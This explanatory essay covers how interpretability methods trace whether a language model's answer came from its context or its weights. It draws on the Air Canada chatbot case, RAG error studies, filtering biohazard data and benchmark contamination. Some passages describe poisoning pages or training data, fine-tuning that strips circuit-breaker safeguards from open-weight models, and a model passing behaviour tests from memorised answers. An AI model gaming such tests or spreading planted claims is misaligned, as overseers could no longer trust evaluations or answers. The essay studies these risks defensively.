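# Can interpretability show where a language model's answer came from, and why does the source matter for safety?

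## What does it mean to ask where an answer came from?

A large language model is a program that continues text. It computes how likely each possible next piece of text is, adds one, and repeats. When it answers a factual question, the facts can come from two places. One is the *context*, meaning everything the model receives when it answers: the question, the earlier conversation, and any documents and tool results. The other is the model's *weights*, the billions of numbers set during training. Information the model takes from its context is *contextual knowledge*, and information stored in the weights is *parametric knowledge*, or memory for short. The *provenance* of an answer is where its content came from. An answer often looks the same whichever source it came from, but *interpretability*, the branch of AI research that studies what goes on inside models, offers some tools for identifying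 the source.

Many systems use *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), in which a search component fetches documents and places them in the context before the model answers. The documents shown beside an answer may not have produced it, though users naturally assume they did.

*The Atlas of In-Context Learning* (Kahardipraja, Achtibat and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a short biography that falsely says Mike Tyson worked as a New York firefighter from 1980 to 1984. Suppose a model is given this biography as context and asked what Tyson has worked as. Tyson was a boxer, and a model trained on web text has almost certainly stored that. So an answer of "boxer" would point to memory, and "firefighter" to the context. A passage altered to contradict what the model remembers is called a *counterfactual context*. If the biography correctly said he was a boxer, the answer "boxer" could have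 come from either source, which is called *overdetermination*.

In a variant of this example, the biography no longer contains the word "firefighter". It states that Tyson was in Ladder Company 12 from 1980 to 1984, and a later sentence adds that everyone in the company fought fires for a living. A model that answers "firefighter" has combined the two sentences to produce an *inferred answer*, one that it neither stored in memory nor read directly in the text. Without the later sentence, the model could still infer the answer, but only by recalling that a ladder company is part of a fire department.

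### Four questions about the source

"Where did this answer come from?" runs together at least four questions, and different evidence settles each.

The broadest question is whether the model used its context or its memory. In the easy case, we can settle this by running the model on the question alone, then again with the false biography added. If the answer changes from "boxer" to "firefighter", the biography caused the change.

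If the context holds twenty retrieved documents, we still have to find which passage supplied the answer. The natural test is to delete a passage and see whether the response changes. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) reason in *ContextCite* that if part of the context led to a response, removing it should substantially affect the response. They measure the effect as the drop in the logarithm of the response's probability. If "firefighter" has probability 0.90 with the biography and 0.09 without it, the drop is about 2.3. Removing a football report might leave the probability at 0.90, a drop of zero. The test fails if the context contains two copies of the biography, because deleting only one changes nothing.

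If the answer came from memory, that memory came from somewhere in the training text. Estimating which training documents most affected a given output is called *training-data attribution*. To settle whether a document mattered, researchers could train the model again without it and ask the same question. Retraining a large model once per document would cost far too much, so all the practical methods estimate the effect instead. In the Tyson example, removing one document would probably not change the answer anyway, because so many other pages contain the same fact.

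We can also ask whether the model had stored the answer or derived it. In the Ladder Company 12 example, the premises are in the passage, so a researcher can easily edit them. If the researcher changes the later sentence to say that the company's members repair bridges, a derived answer should change too. Premises stored in the weights are harder to find and edit. If someone asks a model, without a passage, what kind of venue Tyson competed in, the answer "a ring" might be a stored association, or the model might have derived it by going from Tyson to boxing and from boxing to rings. To tell which, a researcher would have to find "boxing" in the model's internal computation, replace it with "swimming", and see whether the answer becomes "a pool". The distinction also matters for testing models. Augenstein (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and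 Contextual Knowledge*, notes that models have often seen benchmark questions during training and can recall the answers without reasoning, and that small changes in wording then cause drastic drops in performance.

All four questions can apply to one answer. When the later Ladder Company sentence is missing, the model derives "firefighter" from one premise in a particular passage and another in memory, and the remembered premise came from training documents.

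### Causing an answer and supporting it

People who "attribute" an answer to a source may mean either of two things, which Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) named in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*. *Corroborative attribution* identifies a source that supports the answer, whether or not the model used it. *Contributive attribution* identifies the source that caused the answer.

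The test for corroboration takes a piece of output and a source, and returns 1 if the source corroborates the output and 0 if it doesn't. "Corroborates" can mean that the source contains the same words, a valid paraphrase of them, or text from which the claim follows. The definition doesn't refer to the model, so if a different model gave the same answer, the same sources would corroborate it.

Whether a source contributed to an answer can't be judged without reference to the model. Worledge and colleagues score each source from 0 to 1 for its importance to a particular model's output, by comparing that model with one trained without the source. One version compares the *loss*, a measure of how low a probability each model assigns to the original answer. Another compares what the models' answers mean. In their example, a model gives the moon's diameter as 3,475 kilometres. By the second measure,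 a document contributed if removing it from training would change the answer to "at least 3,000 kilometres", but not if the answer would become "3,475,000 metres", which is the same claim.

Their definition of contributive sources strictly covers only training documents. In an appendix, they suggest extending it to the prompt by asking what the model would have output if the source had not been in its context. Cohen-Wang and colleagues use contributive attribution in this wider sense, which also fits the Tyson case.

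A model given a genuine encyclopedia article about Tyson might answer "boxer" and cite the article. The answer is true and the article supports it. But if the model gives the same answer with the same probability when run again without the article, the article probably doesn't explain why the model answered "boxer". Memory is the likelier cause, though the deletion test can't confirm this. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, point out that a supporting passage can score near zero just because the same fact is in the weights, so a low score doesn't show whether a passage is irrelevant or redundant.

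A source can also cause an answer without supporting it. Suppose the article mentions that Tyson once met a firefighter, and the model garbles this and answers "firefighter". No source supports the claim, so a corroborative method may return nothing. A contributive method would return the sentence that the model garbled, which somebody would need to correct the error. Cohen-Wang and colleagues make this argument for studying causes.

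### The parts of a transformer

The models discussed here are *transformers*. A transformer first splits text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. These lists then pass through a stack of *layers*. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta that many of the experiments use, has 32 layers. A token's list of numbers at a given layer is called its *hidden state*. In the early layers, the hidden state for "Tyson" reflects little beyond the word itself, but in later layers it also carries information that the model has added from the surrounding text and from its own weights.

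Each layer does two jobs. *Attention heads* move information from earlier tokens to the current one. For the token at position i, a head computes

zᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ W xⱼ

where xⱼ is the hidden state of the token at position j, W is a matrix that picks out what the head passes on, and Aᵢⱼ is the attention weight, the share of the head's attention that token j receives. If a head at the end of the question puts most of its weight on "firefighter" in the biography, information about that word arrives at the spot where the answer is about to appear. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads.

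*Feed-forward layers*, also called MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers, transform each token's hidden state separately and move nothing between tokens. In their survey *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025), Zhang, Li and colleagues describe a common hypothesis that attention reads from the context while the feed-forward layers store facts in the weights, though they add that this division isn't exclusive.

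After its last layer, the model uses the last token's hidden state to give every token in its vocabulary a score, called a *logit*. It turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each one and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. If "firefighter" (treated as one token) has a logit of 8 and "boxer" has a logit of 6, then "firefighter" is e², or about 7.4, times as probable as "boxer".

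### Ablation, patching and probes

*Ablation* means removing something to see what changes. Researchers can ablate part of the input by deleting a passage from the context, or ablate a component of the model, for instance by setting an attention head's output to zero. Any damage might disturb an answer, so the experiment needs a control. Removing the same number of randomly chosen components should affect the answer much less.

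*Activation patching* replaces an internal value where ablation would remove it. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe it as overwriting some internal values during one run with values saved from a run on a different input. The same technique goes by "causal tracing" and "interchange intervention", among other names. For Tyson the steps would be these (the numbers are invented):

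1. Run the model on the firefighter biography and save the hidden states.
2. Run it on an otherwise identical biography in which Tyson was a gardener. The probability of "firefighter" is 0.02.
3. Run the gardener biography again, but at one layer and one token insert the hidden state saved in step 1. The probability of "firefighter" rises to 0.70.

The patching effect is 0.68, so the inserted hidden state evidently carried enough information to produce the answer. Repeating this for every layer and token maps the answer's path through the model. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) reports such a map for sentences in which a linguist or an actor sees a student and the model has to name who saw the student. The patch worked at the subject in early layers and at the final token in late layers, as one would expect if attention heads had moved the information there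 in between. The results can be sensitive to the set-up, and *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) recommends altered prompts that still resemble the text a model normally handles. A gardener's biography meets that condition, unlike a string of random characters.

A *probe* leaves the model alone. It is a small classifier that a researcher trains to read some property off the hidden states or head outputs. The researcher collects answers whose source is already clear, saves the hidden state h behind each one, and fits a list of weights w and a constant b in

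p = σ(w·h + b)

so that p comes out near 1 for answers from memory and near 0 for answers from the context. The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Boer, Brink and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, use this as their simplest probe. The real test is on answers that played no part in the fitting.

### How to score a probe

Studies of provenance mostly report one of two numbers. The first is the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen memory answer above a randomly chosen context answer. If three memory answers score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two context answers score 0.6 and 0.2, the memory answer scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, all except 0.4 against 0.6. The AUC is then 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking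 gives 1.

F1 is a score for the labels the probe assigns at a fixed cut-off. Suppose 40 of 100 answers come from memory and the other 60 from context, and the probe labels 50 as memory, 30 of them correctly. Its *precision* is 30/50 = 0.60, its *recall* is 30/40 = 0.75, and F1 is their harmonic mean, 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / (0.60 + 0.75) = 0.67. The same calculation for the context label gives 0.73. The *macro-F1* is the average of the two F1 scores, about 0.70.

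The two measures can disagree. A probe that scores every memory answer 0.9 and every context answer 0.8 has a perfect AUC, but it labels every answer as memory if the cut-off is 0.5.

A score also needs a baseline. Boer and colleagues trained classifiers on only the text of their passages, without the model's hidden states. These classifiers reached an F1 of 0.65 to 0.68 because the wording differed slightly between the two kinds of example. On that data, the hypothetical probe above, which scored 0.70, would have shown almost nothing about the model's internals.

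### Reading a signal and showing that the model uses it

Even an excellent probe score shows only that the information is present in the hidden states, not that the model uses it. Belinkov (2021) observed in *Probing Classifiers* that early probing work largely assumed that it did. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) argues that researchers should use probes only to generate hypotheses, and should confirm them with interventions or other methods.

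Experiments support this caution. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects. In the final layer, probes could read the count from the parts of the hidden state that represent the objects, but patching those parts no longer affected the prediction. In the middle layers, patching them changed predictions even though probes recovered little about the count.

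In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied Google's language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct and a probe that separates true statements from false ones. They split the model's hidden states into thousands of components, or features, and ranked them once by how closely they aligned with the probe and again by how sensitive the model's "True" or "False" answer was to them. Only two features appeared in the top 16 of both rankings. The researchers then ablated equal-sized sets of features. Ablating features that ranked high on both measures flipped 13 to 27 per cent of the model's answers, compared with 6 per cent for features that ranked high only on alignment with the probe and 1 per cent for random features.

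Part of that gap comes from the selection method, since a feature had to rank high on sensitivity to enter the shared set. When the team ranked features on half the data and tested them on the other half, the gap narrowed to 12 per cent versus 8.5 per cent. The result also comes from only one probe in one model. But removing the probe-only features shifted the probe's reading far more than removing the shared ones did. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that the features a probe relies on most are the ones that drive the answer.

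The same doubt applies to the Tyson example. A probe that outputs "context" every time the model answers "firefighter" may be detecting where the answer came from, or only that the prompt contains an odd biography. To tell which, researchers can test the probe on cases where the prompt contains the biography but the model still answers "boxer". The probe should switch to "memory" if it tracks the source, but will keep outputting "context" if it only detects odd biographies. Passing this test would make the probe a better measure of the source, but to show that the model relies on the signal, researchers would still have to change the signal and check whether the answer changes too.

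## Why does the source of an answer matter for safety?

In November 2022, on the day their grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that travellers could claim the reduced fare after their trip if they applied within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought two tickets and applied in time, but the airline refused the refund. Its web page on bereavement travel, which the chatbot had linked to in its reply, ruled out claims after the trip.

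Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, and won. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) found negligent misrepresentation because the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. Air Canada had in effect argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal replied that a company is responsible for everything on its website, whether it comes from a static page or a chatbot. It ordered the airline to pay $812.02, including $650.88 in damages.

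Nobody established where the 90-day rule came from. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about the nature of its chatbot, so the ruling doesn't show that it was a language model. Boer and colleagues nevertheless use the case as an example of a language model's hallucination, meaning an untrue or ungrounded output. An employee might have written the reply as part of a script. If a language model did produce it, the rule might have come from an old page, from the model's memory of some other policy, or from a misreading of the correct page.

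The tribunal didn't need to know where the chatbot's rule came from, since the airline was liable either way. In February 2023, a representative admitted that the chatbot's words were misleading and told Moffatt that the airline had noted the issue so that it could update the chatbot. To know what to update, the airline's engineers needed to know where the rule came from.

### Five faults and their repairs

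If the chatbot was a language model with retrieval, at least five different faults could have produced the same false sentence.

| Fault | How it could produce the 90-day rule | Repair | A repair that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| The search missed the right document | The bereavement page never reached the model, which filled the gap | Improve the search, or the way the system cuts pages into passages | Telling the model to follow its documents. The right one isn't there, so at best the model declines to answer |
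| The model ignored the right document | The page was in the context, but the model answered from memory | Train or instruct the model to rely on its context, and remove distracting passages | Improving the search. The page had already arrived |
| The model followed a false document | An old page still promised refunds after travel | Correct or delete the page | Training the model to follow documents more closely. It would repeat the false rule more reliably |
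| The model's memory was wrong or out of date | With no page to go on, the model recalled an old rule | Supply the current policy in the context, or update the weights | Correcting the website. That doesn't change the weights |
| The model drew an invalid inference | The model read about a 90-day limit on other refunds and applied it to bereavement fares | Have the model work in steps that software or a person can check | Adding more correct documents. The premises were already correct |

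These faults can combine. For instance, a failed search often leads a model to answer from memory. If the memory is also wrong, either fixing the search or correcting the memory would help.

Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025), in *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, tested a RAG system on 3,108 English questions in areas such as finance, law and medicine. An automatic grader marked 832 answers wrong, and a second program assigned each error to a stage of the system. The team then changed how the system cut documents into passages and let more passages through to the model, which reduced the errors to 534. Errors assigned to cutting, searching and ranking fell from 560 to 246, while those assigned to the model's handling of its passages rose from 272 to 288. The slight rise isn't surprising, since a question that used to fail because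 the model lacked a document can now fail because the model misuses it.

The counts for each stage are rough. When the researchers checked 377 of the errors by hand, they agreed with the program about the stage in only 57.8 per cent of cases, and the program attributed errors to the model more often than they did. The study also did not test parts of the table. It excluded false documents, and its questions were so specific to their documents that the model could rarely answer from memory. The program attributed only four of the 832 errors mainly to over-reliance on memory.

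An engineer can often identify a failed search without looking inside the model, because the system's logs record which passages the model received. *RAGExplorer* (2026) describes a diagnostic tool that attributes an error to the model only after checking whether the evidence reached it. If all the required evidence was in the context and the answer was still wrong, the tool gives the error a single label covering both overlooking the evidence and reasoning badly from it. *Doctor-RAG* (2026) also has one category, "reasoning error", for wrong answers given despite sufficient evidence. So the logs don't distinguish the second and fifth rows of the table. Deleting the page and asking again would help to separate them. If the answer stays the same, the model probably ignored the page, and if it changes, the model probably used the page and mishandled it. A reliable internal signal of the source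 could do the same without a second run.

Such a signal might also catch a fault that hasn't yet caused an error. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) notes that if a model overrides its documents from memory and the remembered answer happens to be correct, nobody can tell from the answer that it did so. For example, a chatbot might ignore the bereavement page but remember, correctly, that the airline pays no refunds after travel. It would pass every test, but if the airline then changed its policy and updated the page, the chatbot would keep giving the old rule. Boer and colleagues found more errors when models drew on the wrong source, but also that models can use the right source and still be wrong.

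### Which safeguard works against hazardous knowledge?

A correct answer can also be dangerous, for example if it explains how to make a biological weapon. A developer can try to keep such knowledge out of the model's weights, keep documents that contain it out of the context, or block the answers. Keeping it out of the weights does not stop the model from repeating instructions it reads on a web page.

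*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested how well the first approach works. The researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. One model got the unfiltered text. For the others, the researchers removed documents that might teach knowledge related to biological threats. A program flagged any document containing at least two terms from a list of about 6,000. The stricter filter removed every flagged document, which came to 8.42 per cent of the documents in the main training phase and 9.36 per cent in a shorter final phase. In the weaker version, a small classifier reviewed the flagged documents in the final phase and restored some, which reduced the share removed in that phase to 4.96 per cent. The full two-stage filter added less than 1 per cent to the computation needed for training.

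The team measured the effect with WMDP-Bio, a public set of four-option questions about biology that is harmless in itself but related to more dangerous knowledge. Always choosing the longest option scores 46 per cent on this test, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing, so the researchers dropped questions that other models could guess from the options alone. They also built a version that never shows the model the options side by side. The filtered models scored at about chance on that version and showed no clear loss of general knowledge.

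This is the retraining test for contributive attribution, and removing a whole subject at once makes it practical. The models had the same design and settings and differed only in their training text, so the result is strong evidence that the unfiltered model's knowledge came from the kind of documents the filter removed.

The team then tried to restore the knowledge by *fine-tuning* the filtered models, which means training them further on new text. Anyone can do this to an *open-weight* model, because anyone can download it. After 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant biology papers, the filtered models had improved but still scored below the unfiltered one. Safeguards added after training have usually failed within several hundred steps. One of them, *circuit breaking*, trains a model so that hazardous text disrupts its internal processing, and fine-tuning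 on ordinary Wikipedia articles undid it. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps isn't much in absolute terms. They think an attacker would find high-quality hazardous text harder to get than computing power.

The experiment most relevant to the source of an answer used 1,000 new questions, each written from the abstract of a biology paper. The models answered them once "closed-book", from memory, and once "open-book", with the abstract in the context. EleutherAI, which led the work, reports in its summary, *Deep Ignorance*, that the filtered model did little better than chance closed-book but came close to the unfiltered model open-book. Filtering had removed the knowledge from the weights, but the model could still read it from the context. Models with circuit breaking resisted answering even with the abstract in the context, but every defence failed when the researchers combined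 fine-tuning with the open-book test.

A developer whose model can search the web therefore needs controls on what the search returns or on what the model writes, even if the training data was filtered well. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person with the same search tool could read the documents directly, so the model may add little. They also suggest that a company that keeps its weights private could filter the training data and then connect the model to a database of sensitive biology only for users it trusts.

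The experiment tested small models with multiple-choice questions. A more capable model might be able to infer some of the missing facts from the ordinary biology left in its training data, and neither the filter nor controls on search would stop an answer inferred this way. An experiment at this scale provides little evidence of how likely such inference is.

Filters also miss some hazardous text. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, report a similar experiment at Anthropic, covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Filtering cut accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities by 33 per cent, measured relative to chance, so much of the capability remained. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes labelling hazardous text accurately at scale as a critical challenge. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data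 filtering* (2026) adds that unwanted passages often appear in otherwise harmless documents, so removing whole documents also discards harmless text.

If a model trained on filtered data answers a hazardous question, the filter may have missed some documents, a search tool may have supplied the answer, or the model may have worked it out. Asking again with the search tool switched off would test whether the tool supplied it. It is harder to tell whether the model learned the answer from missed documents or worked it out, and outsiders rarely have the training data to check. Stella Biderman, one of the *Deep Ignorance* researchers, told Fortune (*Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons*, 2025) that AI companies are "incredibly secretive" about how they train their models.

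### Remembered test items

Developers also use tests to decide whether a model is safe to release. If the model saw the solutions in training, which researchers call *contamination*, its score is a much less reliable measure of how it would do on new problems.

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 programming problems, each based on a real bug that was reported and fixed in one of 12 open-source projects. The model receives the bug report and the code from before the fix, and must write a change that passes hidden tests. Since the projects are public, the original fixes are on the web, where companies collect training text. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports OpenAI's audit of the benchmark and its decision to stop using it.

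In the audit, engineers reviewed 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and judged 59.4 per cent of them to have serious flaws. Often the hidden tests required a detail that the task description never mentioned. The auditors chose tasks that o3 found difficult, so the same percentage may not apply to the whole benchmark, but the flawed tasks they found already make up about 82 of its 500 problems.

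The second problem was contamination, which the flawed tasks helped to expose. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a new parameter called "edit_only", which the task description did not explicitly ask for. In its reasoning before the answer, GPT-5.2 wrote that this parameter might have been added around version 4.1 of the software, and it then used the parameter. The version number can't have come from the task description, but the model could have remembered it from the software's release notes.

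OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models from different companies, with up to 15 turns per task to draw out anything they had memorized. GPT-5.2 reproduced one fix exactly from a fragment of the description. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 quoted word for word a programmer's comment from another fix. Google's Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's identification number, produced details of the description and the fix, including line numbers. GPT-5 had access to the solutions and could have leaked hints, so OpenAI used another model to check for leaks. A leak is unlikely to explain the Gemini result.

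This is good evidence that all three models had memorized some of the test. It is less clear how much of their scores came from memory, because a model that can recite a fix when prompted to may still have solved the problem by reasoning in the ordinary test. OpenAI reports evidence that models were more likely to solve problems they had seen, but its audit doesn't show how much of any model's score came from memory rather than reasoning.

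Flawed tests make a model look less capable than it is, while remembered solutions make it look better at new work than it is. OpenAI at first recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, having found contamination there to be rarer and milder. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* later withdrew the recommendation because about 30 per cent of the tasks were broken. According to the same post, the company uses such results in deployment and safety decisions, so errors in them affect more than model rankings.

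Contamination is more worrying in a test of good behaviour than in a test of dangerous skills, where it might lead to too much caution. A model that had memorised which answers the testers wanted could pass a behaviour test without being likely to behave the same way in new situations.

### Corrupted training data and corrupted pages

Someone who wants a model to spread a false claim could plant it in a page the system retrieves, or in text that a developer later uses for training. A user would see the same false answer in both cases.

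If a planted false claim is in a retrieved page, it affects only answers to questions that bring up that page. The operator can remove the page from the search index, and the answers should go back to normal at once. If the claim is in the model's weights, it can affect every product that uses the model, including those with no search tool, and deleting the original page doesn't help. The developer has to retrain the model, fine-tune it, or filter the claim from its outputs, and should also look for other false claims planted by the same person or group. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* describes capabilities as extremely hard to remove once a model has acquired them, and a false belief could also be hard to remove.

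The obvious first test is to delete the suspect page and ask again. If the false answer persists, it could come from a second copy in the context or from the weights. A public web page can easily end up in both the search index and the training data. Either source could then produce the answer on its own, so the operator has to fix both. An investigator who stops after finding the bad page would miss the false information in the weights.

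### Is it enough to check whether the answer is true?

A sceptic could accept all this and still say that an overseer has no need of provenance. The overseer needs to know whether the airline will honour a refund rule, and can find out by reading the airline's policy, without knowing what caused the chatbot to state the rule. *Position*, a 2026 conference paper on provenance and parametric knowledge, proposes a rule that would put this into practice. In factual settings, a system should make a claim only if it can point to evidence that entails it, and should otherwise decline to answer. The paper argues for traceable claims, but its test requires only corroboration, so an answer the model remembered from training would pass as long as some document supported it.

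To decide whether to release a single answer, it is better to check whether it is true than to trace its source, because an answer from the right source can still be wrong. Comparing the chatbot's reply with the bereavement page would have caught the false rule before Moffatt saw it, whatever had caused the error.

The sceptic is partly right about repairs. Marking an answer false doesn't show which row of the table applies, but an engineer could try different repairs and see which reduces the errors. This works when repairs are quick and easy to try and many questions have known answers, but it works badly when one of the candidate repairs is retraining the model. Trial and error also wouldn't reveal the chatbot that ignores its documents and happens to be right, although checking every answer against the current policy would catch its first mistake after the policy changed.

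Checking whether an answer is true doesn't protect against hazardous knowledge, because the correct answers are the harmful ones. An overseer who controls the system can block these answers without knowing their source. But once a company has released a model's weights, it can't force anyone to keep the block in place, so it matters a great deal whether the knowledge is in the weights.

A correct answer to a test question is correct whether the model remembered it or worked it out, so an overseer learns nothing new by checking it again. Test writers can avoid the question of where an answer came from by writing new problems and keeping them private. OpenAI says it will invest in tests of this kind. Where writing new problems is practical, it is probably a better remedy than trying to separate remembered answers from reasoned ones in an old test.

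The objection is weakest when the source is corrupted, because the evidence used to check the answer may be corrupted too. If someone plants a false refund rule on a page and the checker consults the same page, the claim passes. The overseer needs evidence that is independent of the answer's source, and can't be sure of having it without some idea of what that source was. Sometimes there is no evidence to consult. A model might advise that two drugs are safe to take together when nobody has tested the combination. A doctor would have reason to treat that advice differently depending on whether the model remembered it from a forum post or inferred it from well-established facts about both drugs, even though neither source would settle whether it was true.

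## How does a model recall a fact, and how does it copy one from the prompt?

An internal signal can show the source of an answer only if a model works differently when it recalls a fact than when it copies one from the prompt. Researchers have studied both processes, mostly with very short prompts. Much of the work on recall used GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, and GPT-J, an open model from 2021. Experiments on these outdated models show how a transformer can recall a fact, but current models may do it differently.

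### Recalling a fact

*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) describes recall as a three-step process. One of its example prompts is "Beats Music is owned by", which a model should complete with "Apple". "Beats Music" is the subject, "is owned by" expresses the relation, and "Apple" is the attribute the model has to find.

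1. Early feed-forward layers enrich the subject. At its last token, "Music", they add information about Beats Music to the hidden state, including much that the prompt doesn't ask for.
2. Attention heads carry the relation, "is owned by", to the last token of the prompt, where the answer will appear.
3. In the upper layers, attention heads extract the attribute, "Apple", from the subject's hidden state and bring it to the last token.

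The evidence comes from about 1,200 prompts for each model, all of which the model completed correctly. The researchers used the *logit lens* to see what the subject's hidden state contained. This technique applies the calculation that normally produces the final logits to hidden states from earlier layers, where it works only roughly. For "Joe Montana", the high-scoring tokens in layer 22 of GPT-J included "football", "NFL" and "quarterback". The researchers then measured what share of each subject's 50 highest-scoring tokens appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about that subject, ignoring common words. In the upper layers, the share was close to half. When they set the output of ten consecutive early feed-forward layers in GPT-2 to zero, the share fell by about 88 per cent. Doing the same to attention layers reduced it by less than 30 per cent.

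To find out when information reaches the last token, the team stopped it from attending to chosen parts of the prompt across several consecutive layers. Blocking the subject in the middle and upper layers cut the probability of the correct answer by up to 60 per cent. Blocking the rest of the prompt cut it by 35 to 45 per cent, with the greatest effect in earlier layers. Information about the relation therefore seems to reach the last token before the attribute.

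For the extraction step, the researchers applied the logit lens to what each attention layer added at the last token. In 68.2 per cent of the GPT-2 prompts, at least one attention layer's top-scoring token was the model's eventual answer. The figure for feed-forward layers was 31.3 per cent. Blocking attention to the subject reduced the attention layers' figure to 30.2 per cent. The answer ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's hidden state, so the heads did more than pass on whatever was most prominent there. Extraction also depended on the enrichment, because the extraction rate fell by up to half when the researchers gave the heads versions of the subject's hidden state from earlier layers.

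The three steps describe what the model does on most of the prompts, but on nearly a third of them the researchers saw no extraction by attention. The logit lens is also an approximation, and is least reliable in early layers. The interventions make the account much more convincing than the logit lens would alone.

Some attention heads appear to store facts, which complicates the common hypothesis that attention reads the context and feed-forward layers store facts. Geva and colleagues found a head whose weights linked the subject to the answer in 30.2 per cent of the extractions in GPT-2 and 39.3 per cent in GPT-J. *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) describes such a head in the smallest GPT-2 model. The head's weights produce the names of capital cities when given only the initial vector for a country's name, before any layer has enriched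 it. The head is mainly active when the prompt concerns countries. Activity in an attention head therefore does not prove that the answer came from the context, since the head may be supplying a remembered fact.

### Where tracing finds a fact, and where editing changes it

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, had earlier looked for the hidden states that matter most in recall. Their method, *causal tracing*, is a form of activation patching that uses random noise instead of an altered prompt. One of their prompts is "The Space Needle is in downtown", which a model should complete with "Seattle". Adding noise to the initial vectors for "The Space Needle" obscures the subject, and the probability of "Seattle" falls sharply. The researchers then restore hidden states from the normal run, one at a time, and measure how far the probability recovers.

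The team ran this on 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion weights. The noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single hidden state, at the last token of the subject in layer 15, recovered 8.7 of those points. At that token, restoring the output of feed-forward layers recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with only 1.6 for attention layers. Attention mattered more at the last token of the prompt. This fits the later three-step account, in which feed-forward layers add information about the subject and attention then carries the result to the end of the prompt.

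Meng and colleagues proposed that the middle feed-forward layers store the facts, and they tested this by trying to change one. Their editing method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), treats a matrix W in a feed-forward layer as a memory that converts keys into values. The key k is a vector that represents the subject, and the value v is a vector chosen to make the model give a new answer, such as "Paris" for the Space Needle. ROME replaces W with

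W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, where Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

Multiplying W′ by k gives exactly v, so the layer now returns the new value for this subject. The matrix C summarises the keys that the layer normally receives, and including it limits the damage to other stored facts. ROME changed the model's answers very reliably, which seemed to confirm that tracing had found where the facts were stored.

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether editing a fact works best at the layer where its tracing effect is largest, as it should if tracing finds where the fact is stored. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J and used ROME to insert a false answer for each one at various layers. They scored each edit by how much it raised the probability of the false answer, as a fraction of the largest possible rise.

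Tracing located many facts in layers outside the range that editing methods normally change, but edits within that range still worked on those facts. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and editing success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8 per cent.

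ROME scored above 96 per cent on average at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. Hase and colleagues found much the same with other editing methods and other tasks, including erasing a fact, where success varied more, so ROME's high scores alone don't explain the result. Tracing explained at most an additional 3.2 per cent of the variation in any of these tests. Hase and colleagues suggest that information builds up gradually across layers, so an edit in one layer can override what other layers contribute.

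Causal tracing still shows which hidden states carry a fact while the model produces an answer, and that is the more useful thing to know for provenance. It doesn't tell a developer which weights to change to remove a dangerous fact, and a successful edit doesn't prove that the fact was stored in the edited layer. The largest model Hase and colleagues tested was GPT-J, and they caution that larger models may behave differently.

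### Copying from the prompt

The simplest known copying mechanism is the *induction head*. If a sequence contains the token A followed by B, and A appears again later, an induction head raises the probability that B comes next. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) explains how two heads in different layers do this. At every position, the earlier head adds information about the previous token, so the hidden state for B also records that A came just before it. When A appears again, the later head (the induction head proper) uses this information to attend to B and raises B's logit. If the prompt contains "Tyson worked as a firefighter" and later "Tyson worked as a", induction heads will make "firefighter" more likely as the next word.

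The mechanism works for any A and B. Olsson and colleagues identified induction heads by testing them on repeated sequences of random tokens, which no model could have memorised. They studied 34 transformers and ablated heads more than 50,000 times. In small models, removing induction heads greatly reduced how much the model benefited from earlier text. Their evidence for large models was mainly correlational, and they hypothesised, but did not establish, that these heads account for most use of context.

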